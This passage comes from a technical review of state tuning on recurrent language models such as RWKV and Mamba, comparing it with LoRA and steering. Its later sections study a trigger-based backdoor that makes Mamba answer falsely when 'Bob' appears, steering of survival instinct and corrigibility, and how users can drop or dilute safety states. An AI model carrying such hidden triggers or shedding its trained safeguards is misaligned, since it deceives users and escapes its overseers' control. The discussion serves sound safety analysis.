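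Restricting LoRA to attention may not have been a handicap, however. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B on 2,000 GSM8K problems. The untuned model solved 29.7% of the test problems. LoRA on the attention layers raised this to 39.8% and LoRA on all layers to 37.5%, while LoRA on the recurrent layers alone cut it to 14.8%. With at most 256 test problems and one run each, the first two LoRA scores are too close to separate, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop from adapting only the recurrent layers. But adapting the attention and feed-forward layers together also lowered the score to 14.8%, even though adapting either alone improved it. This suggests that some runs went wrong for reasons unrelated to the choice of layers.

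Young also tested prefix tuning on an ordinary Transformer, Qwen2.5-3B, where it lost 13.9 points on average, and takes this as a sign that recurrence is important. The comparison changes both the model and the method, so it provides little evidence about the effect of either.

Outside programming, Qwen3.5-4B gained much less, improving by 4.8 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 2.8 on GSM8K. It did not improve on Spider, where the model translates questions into database queries. Young's explanation is that queries nearly always begin the same way, so tuning the initial state can change little. Experiments on Mamba show that state tuning does work on Spider when it has thousands of examples, so this can't be a general limit.

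### Mamba and state-offset tuning

Kang and colleagues compared state tuning with LoRA and with their own method, state-offset tuning, on Mamba and its successor, Mamba-2. They ran each experiment once. Spider scores are percentages of correct queries, and GLUE scores are averages over seven tasks. DART, where the model turns structured data into sentences, is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts.

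| Model and test | State tuning | State-offset tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M, GLUE | 77.4 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Mamba 1.4B, Spider | 51.8 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Mamba 2.8B, Spider | 59.7 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, Spider | 54.3 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| Mamba-2 130M, DART | 37.2 | 46.3 | 49.6 |

On the original Mamba, state tuning trails LoRA in every comparison, and the table understates the gap because Kang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the recurrent module, which is not where it works best. Galim and colleagues applied LoRA to the linear projections around that module and reached up to 61.8% on Spider with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ten points above state tuning. In their GLUE comparison, LoRA averaged 80.5 and state tuning 76.8, with LoRA winning six of the seven tasks and tying on the other.

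State-offset tuning does better because its effect doesn't fade. Instead of starting Mamba's state from the trained numbers h′, it adds them each time the model reads the state:

$$\hat{y}_t = y_t + C_t h'$$

Here y_t is the untuned output, and C_t reads the state at token t. The offset never enters the recurrence, so later tokens can't erase it. Kang and colleagues show that this has the same effect as a trained artificial token that always follows the newest real token. But the model has to do an extra addition at every token, and the software must support this because loading a different starting state is not enough.

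If fading limits state tuning, the gap between the two methods should grow with the length of the text, and the results fit this. On GLUE, whose longest examples have about 600 tokens according to Galim and colleagues, the gap is 1.1 points. On Spider, with examples of up to 1,412 tokens, it is more than 5 points on both Mamba models. These are different tasks, so length may not be the only reason. Young also tried a version of state-offset tuning on Qwen3.5-4B. Its constant offset gained 27.1 points on HumanEval, while state tuning's one-time change to the starting state gained 23.5 points, or 87% as much, in the same set of runs.

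### Matrix states or small datasets?

Young hypothesizes that state tuning beats LoRA on Qwen3.5 but loses to it on Mamba because the models' states have different forms. In the original Mamba, each channel's state has 16 numbers that evolve separately. The state of a GatedDeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-4B has 32 matrices of 128 × 128, or 524,288 numbers. Young argues that full matrices can store relations between features that Mamba's state can't. If so, RWKV should benefit from state tuning too, since its states are also matrices.

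Kang and colleagues had already tested matrix-valued states on Mamba-2, the type of recurrent layer that FalconH1 uses, although Young writes that no earlier study of fine-tuning for recurrent models had done so. In the last two rows of their table, state tuning scored 8.9 points higher than LoRA on Spider and 12.4 points lower on DART.

Both gaps depend heavily on which LoRA run is used for comparison. Galim and colleagues, an overlapping group, also applied LoRA to the recurrent module of the same two models, but at a lower rank. They got 54.1% on Spider, compared with 45.4% in the other run, and 40.1 on DART, compared with 49.6. State tuning roughly matches their Spider score and falls 3 points short on DART. When they applied LoRA to all layers, the Spider score rose to 64.5%, well above state tuning. The Mamba-2 results therefore offer little support for the hypothesis.

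The distinction between the two kinds of state is also less clear than Young suggests. In Young's own equation, Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by a single number at each token, so its entries evolve as separately as Mamba's do. Mamba-2 certainly has a larger state, though. The number of values trained in state tuning equals 1.84% of the number of weights in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, compared with 0.23% for the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba and about 0.2% for the 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7. RWKV-7 thus resembles GatedDeltaNet in its update rule and the original Mamba in the relative size of its state, so the hypothesis gives no firm prediction for it.

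The amount of training data explains the pattern at least as well. State tuning beat LoRA when trained on 48 programming solutions and on 99 songs. With so few examples, a method that can change very little has less room to overfit. Most of state tuning's losses came on tasks with thousands of examples. Young also found that more data soon stopped helping. The gain on HumanEval was 25.4 points with 10 solutions, 22.6 with 25 and 22.6 with 50. Results within GLUE don't show this trend. LoRA led by 3.6 points on the smallest task, which has about 2,500 examples, and by 3.0 on the largest, which has almost 400,000. But even the smallest GLUE task has about fifty times as many examples as Young used. Training the same RWKV text model with both methods on 50, 500 and 5,000 examples would test this explanation directly.

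## Using state files to control an open model

RWKV claims in its tutorial that state tuning "can even be used for alignment because of its strong transferability". Alignment means getting a model to behave as the people responsible for it intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests. RWKV doesn't define transferability here or cite an experiment.

RWKV describes all its public releases as base models, so someone has to supply such behaviour. According to the notes in rwkv-rs' *rwkv7-g1-st*, a converted set of RWKV-7 weights, the included chat template does not mean the models are safety aligned.

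To control an open model with a state file, a deployer would need the trained behaviour to last through a long conversation, carry over to requests unlike the training examples, and persist when a user asks for the opposite. The published experiments on state tuning provide only indirect evidence on the first two requirements and almost none on the third.

### Duration, new inputs and contrary instructions

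In the music experiments, the tuned model's recurrent state remained different from the base model's throughout a short task. In Young's programming experiments, all 27 answers that tuning corrected diverged from the old ones within the first 40 characters. Refusals are harder because the request that calls for one may come thousands of tokens into a conversation, when the effect of S_0 may already have faded.

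Young lists only programming solutions as training data, so the mathematics scores seem to show how a state tuned on code performs on new kinds of input. If so, at most about a fifth of the gain on code carried over to mathematics, and none to database queries. These are gains in ability, and a disposition to refuse may not generalise in the same way.

Young's results also include side effects. In one run, tuning all 24 recurrent layers made the model fail four problems that the base model had solved. Tuning only the last eight layers caused no such failures but improved the model less. A safety state could have similar side effects, such as making the model refuse harmless requests.

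The closest thing to a test of instruction-following comes from music generation. MIDI-RWKV accepts control tokens that set, for example, how many notes a bar should contain. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier found that the state-tuned model usually followed these slightly better than the base model, while the LoRA versions followed them slightly worse. This is useful for someone who wants to tune a model's style and still control it with instructions, but it may be a safety problem, because a model that still follows instructions well may also follow an instruction to drop the trained behaviour. The safety concern is a guess, since the control tokens didn't contradict the tuned style.

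A direct test would take little compute. One could tune a state on refusals, make a new harmful request after zero to 10,000 tokens of ordinary conversation, and repeat the test with an instruction to ignore earlier habits. One could also train a LoRA adapter on the same examples for comparison, and use harmless requests to check whether the model had merely learned to refuse everything.

### Steering a recurrent model

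More direct evidence on alignment comes from steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried it on Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-5 7B after fine-tuning both on chat data. They tried to steer seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

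The test questions had two possible answers, A and B. One of them, which appears in the extended version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For every question, the researchers ran the model on a version that ended with the letter matching the behaviour and on another that ended with the opposite letter. They recorded the activations at that letter and subtracted the averages:

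$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{opposite}]$$

Here h is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. During the test, they multiplied v by a number m, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour. They made a second vector in the same way from the recurrent state.

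The effects were modest. Steering Mamba's residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 (for survival instinct). The largest change in BTLM-3B, a Transformer of similar size, was 0.2. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal, which are among the behaviours a deployer would most want to control. It also affected RWKV-5 less than Llama 2 7B on those two behaviours, though its effect on RWKV-5 was more consistent across layers.

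Steering the recurrent state worked on both recurrent models. Combining it with residual-stream steering usually gave a slightly larger effect than either alone, but always less than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state. They report the best layer for each strength, so a deployer who had to fix one layer in advance should expect a smaller effect. Choosing a letter is also much easier to measure than refusing a request in conversation.

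They also steered free text. They added a state vector made from the contrast between "Use French" and "Write in English" after a request for a story about dogs, and RWKV-5 told the story in French. A vector made from the contrast between text messages and novels produced a chatty post about earphones at strength 1, but only "U ok?" at strength 2. These are single examples, but they show that one change to the state can set the language or tone of a whole paragraph, and that too large a change can ruin the answer.

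Residual-stream steering adds its vector at every token of the answer. State steering in the story examples adds it once, at the last token of the prompt, while state tuning sets S_0 before the first token. If the prompt ends at token T, the direct contributions to the state at a later token t are

$$\text{state tuning: } S_0\,G_1\cdots G_t \qquad\qquad \text{state steering: } m\Delta\,G_{T+1}\cdots G_t$$

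where Δ is the state vector and each G is the factor by which one token changes the old state. Suppose every factor keeps 99% and the prompt has 500 tokens. A hundred tokens into the answer, 37% of the steering vector remains, but only 0.2% of S_0. Success with state steering therefore doesn't show that a tuned S_0 would last. On the other hand, training can search for the S_0 that best produces the desired answers, while steering uses a difference of averages that nobody has optimised for the task.

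### Training preferences into the weights

The main alternative is to change the model itself. A developer known as OpenMOSE maintains a toolkit for this, which RWKV recommends on its fine-tuning page, though RWKV lists it elsewhere as under development. It offers two methods that learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right]\right)$$

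where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_0 is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other brings it down to 0.22. ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, does without the frozen copy and adds a preference term to ordinary training on the preferred answer.

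New weights act on every token, so their effect doesn't fade as the effect of S_0 does, but they require a much larger file. OpenMOSE's DPO-trained model, *RWKV-5.2-3b-World-DPO*, is 6.13 GB, almost 600 times the size of a state file for a 3B model.

DPO could be used to tune S_0, because its loss doesn't depend on which parameters are trained. The training would then use bad answers as well as good ones. OpenMOSE's *RWKV-Dev* contains two ORPO-trained models with almost identical names. One name ends in "state1", and that model is 4.1 GB rather than 4.09 GB, so it may include a tuned state. The 42-byte readme is too short to explain the difference or report a safety test.

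### Who can change the behaviour

A company that runs an RWKV model on its own server can load a state file that its users can't unload, because they send only text. The company can load a different file for each customer, and if a behaviour causes problems, it can restore the base model exactly by resetting the state to zeros. An outside auditor can check the weights against the public release. If they match, any change in behaviour must come from the state, the prompt or the software's settings.

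The company has no such control over people who run the model on their own machines, since they can leave the file out or mount another one. The RWKV project presents this openness as an advantage because users can share the files they train. A company can't impose its choices on people who hold the weights through preference training either, but undoing that training is harder than leaving out a file because the user needs the original weights or has to train the model again.

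The table compares a state file with a system prompt (a written instruction placed before the conversation) and with a LoRA adapter. The comparison is based on how the methods work in RWKV, not on an experiment comparing them.

| Method | Inspection | Persistence | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone who has the text can read it | Acts through the recurrent state and can fade | Start without the text |
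| State file | Numbers only, so an auditor has to test the behaviour | Acts through the recurrent state and can fade | Start from zeros |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Numbers only, as above | Acts at every token | Unload the adapter |
| Merged LoRA adapter | Visible only by comparison with the original weights | Acts at every token | Restore the original weights or subtract the adapter |

A state file persists little better than a system prompt, because RWKV keeps both in the same memory. The prompt also has the advantage that a deployer can repeat it halfway through a conversation. Reloading S_0 at that point would erase what the model has read. Adding S_0 to the current state, much as in state steering, would avoid this, but S_0 was not trained for that use.

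The main weakness of a state file is that it is hard to inspect, though some research suggests that states are not entirely opaque. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) gave Mamba 2.8B short lists of examples from simple tasks, such as translating words or forming plurals, and saved the resulting states. When the model then read new examples of a task, it needed only two for its state to be reliably closest to a saved state from the same task. In *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao (2026) ran a 0.1-billion-parameter RWKV-7 on prompts that assign a role and found that the states for programmers and system administrators were separated from those for poets and storytellers.

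An auditor might therefore compare an unknown state file with a library of known states. But tasks that Mamba could not learn also formed clusters, so a match may indicate a state's subject but not what the model will do. Both groups made their maps with t-SNE, which reduces data to two dimensions, and Pióro and colleagues note that the patterns were much clearer with t-SNE than with a simpler projection.

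Hidden triggers make inspection even harder. Paulo and colleagues used LoRA to train Mamba to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Tests without that name would miss the problem. The researchers could often recover the right answer with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The best type of probe averaged 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was close to chance on two of the eleven tasks, modular arithmetic and squaring. A state file might contain a similar trigger despite its small size.

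Opening a stranger's state file can also be a security risk, because RWKV-PEFT saves states in PyTorch's .pth format, which can carry executable code as well as numbers. The safetensors format, which rwkv-rs uses for its converted weights, stores only the numbers and their descriptions.

### Combining states

A deployer might want to combine one state file for safety with another for style. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier say tuned states can't be combined, but they don't report trying it. A head can start from only one S_0, but a user can average two state files for the same model. In the lowest layer, each file then contributes half of what it would alone. In the layers above, the effect of the averaged state can't be predicted by adding the effects of the two files.

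Pióro and colleagues tested such mixtures with states produced by reading text. Averaging eight states, each made from four examples of a task, worked as well as, or slightly better than, reading all the examples in one sequence. They also mixed a state from counting in English with one from translating English into French, and Mamba continued with the next number in French, "quinze". This required a weighted average, and they report no success rate.

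Order matters more in continuous text. In a single layer, one can combine the states of two passages exactly by shrinking the first as much as reading the second passage would have, then adding the second. Pióro and colleagues tried this on 10,000 news texts. The model predicted the next passage better from the combined state than from a plain average of the two states. It still did worse than when it read both passages in order, because each layer's input depends on the layers below.

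Training a model's weights on mixed states seems to help it use them. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) reports that, after full fine-tuning, Mamba-2 could answer questions from the pooled states of separately read documents about as well as when it read the documents together. State tuning leaves the weights frozen, so it can't prepare the model this way.

Xiao, whose April 2025 preprint contained the unfinished benchmark table, used a generative model to blend two RWKV-7 states. One state came from a request for a story about perseverance, and the other came from a prompt about a desert facing climate change. The resulting story combined the two themes, but it is a single example.

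Trained states may mix less well than states the model produces by reading text. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier found that their tuned models started in states far from the region where those states later settled. Along the two main directions of variation, the states from two of their three runs nearly coincided and the third lay elsewhere, but all three runs scored about the same. The average of two good states could therefore fail to work. If averaging does work, anyone who has the model will also be able to weaken a safety state by mixing in another state.

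### Misuse

Kang and colleagues warn that efficient methods like state-offset tuning could help people adapt models to harmful or biased data, and they call for constraints on fine-tuning and for monitoring. The warning applies equally to state tuning. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier worry about users who imitate other people's musical styles, including copyrighted work.

LoRA already makes both possible at a similar cost, and a small adapter is no harder to share than a state file. Monitoring would have the same gap for both methods, since a website can screen uploaded files but cannot detect what people train at home.

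State tuning may help more when examples are scarce, as they often are for a single artist. With only four waltzes as training data, it preserved content better than LoRA did.
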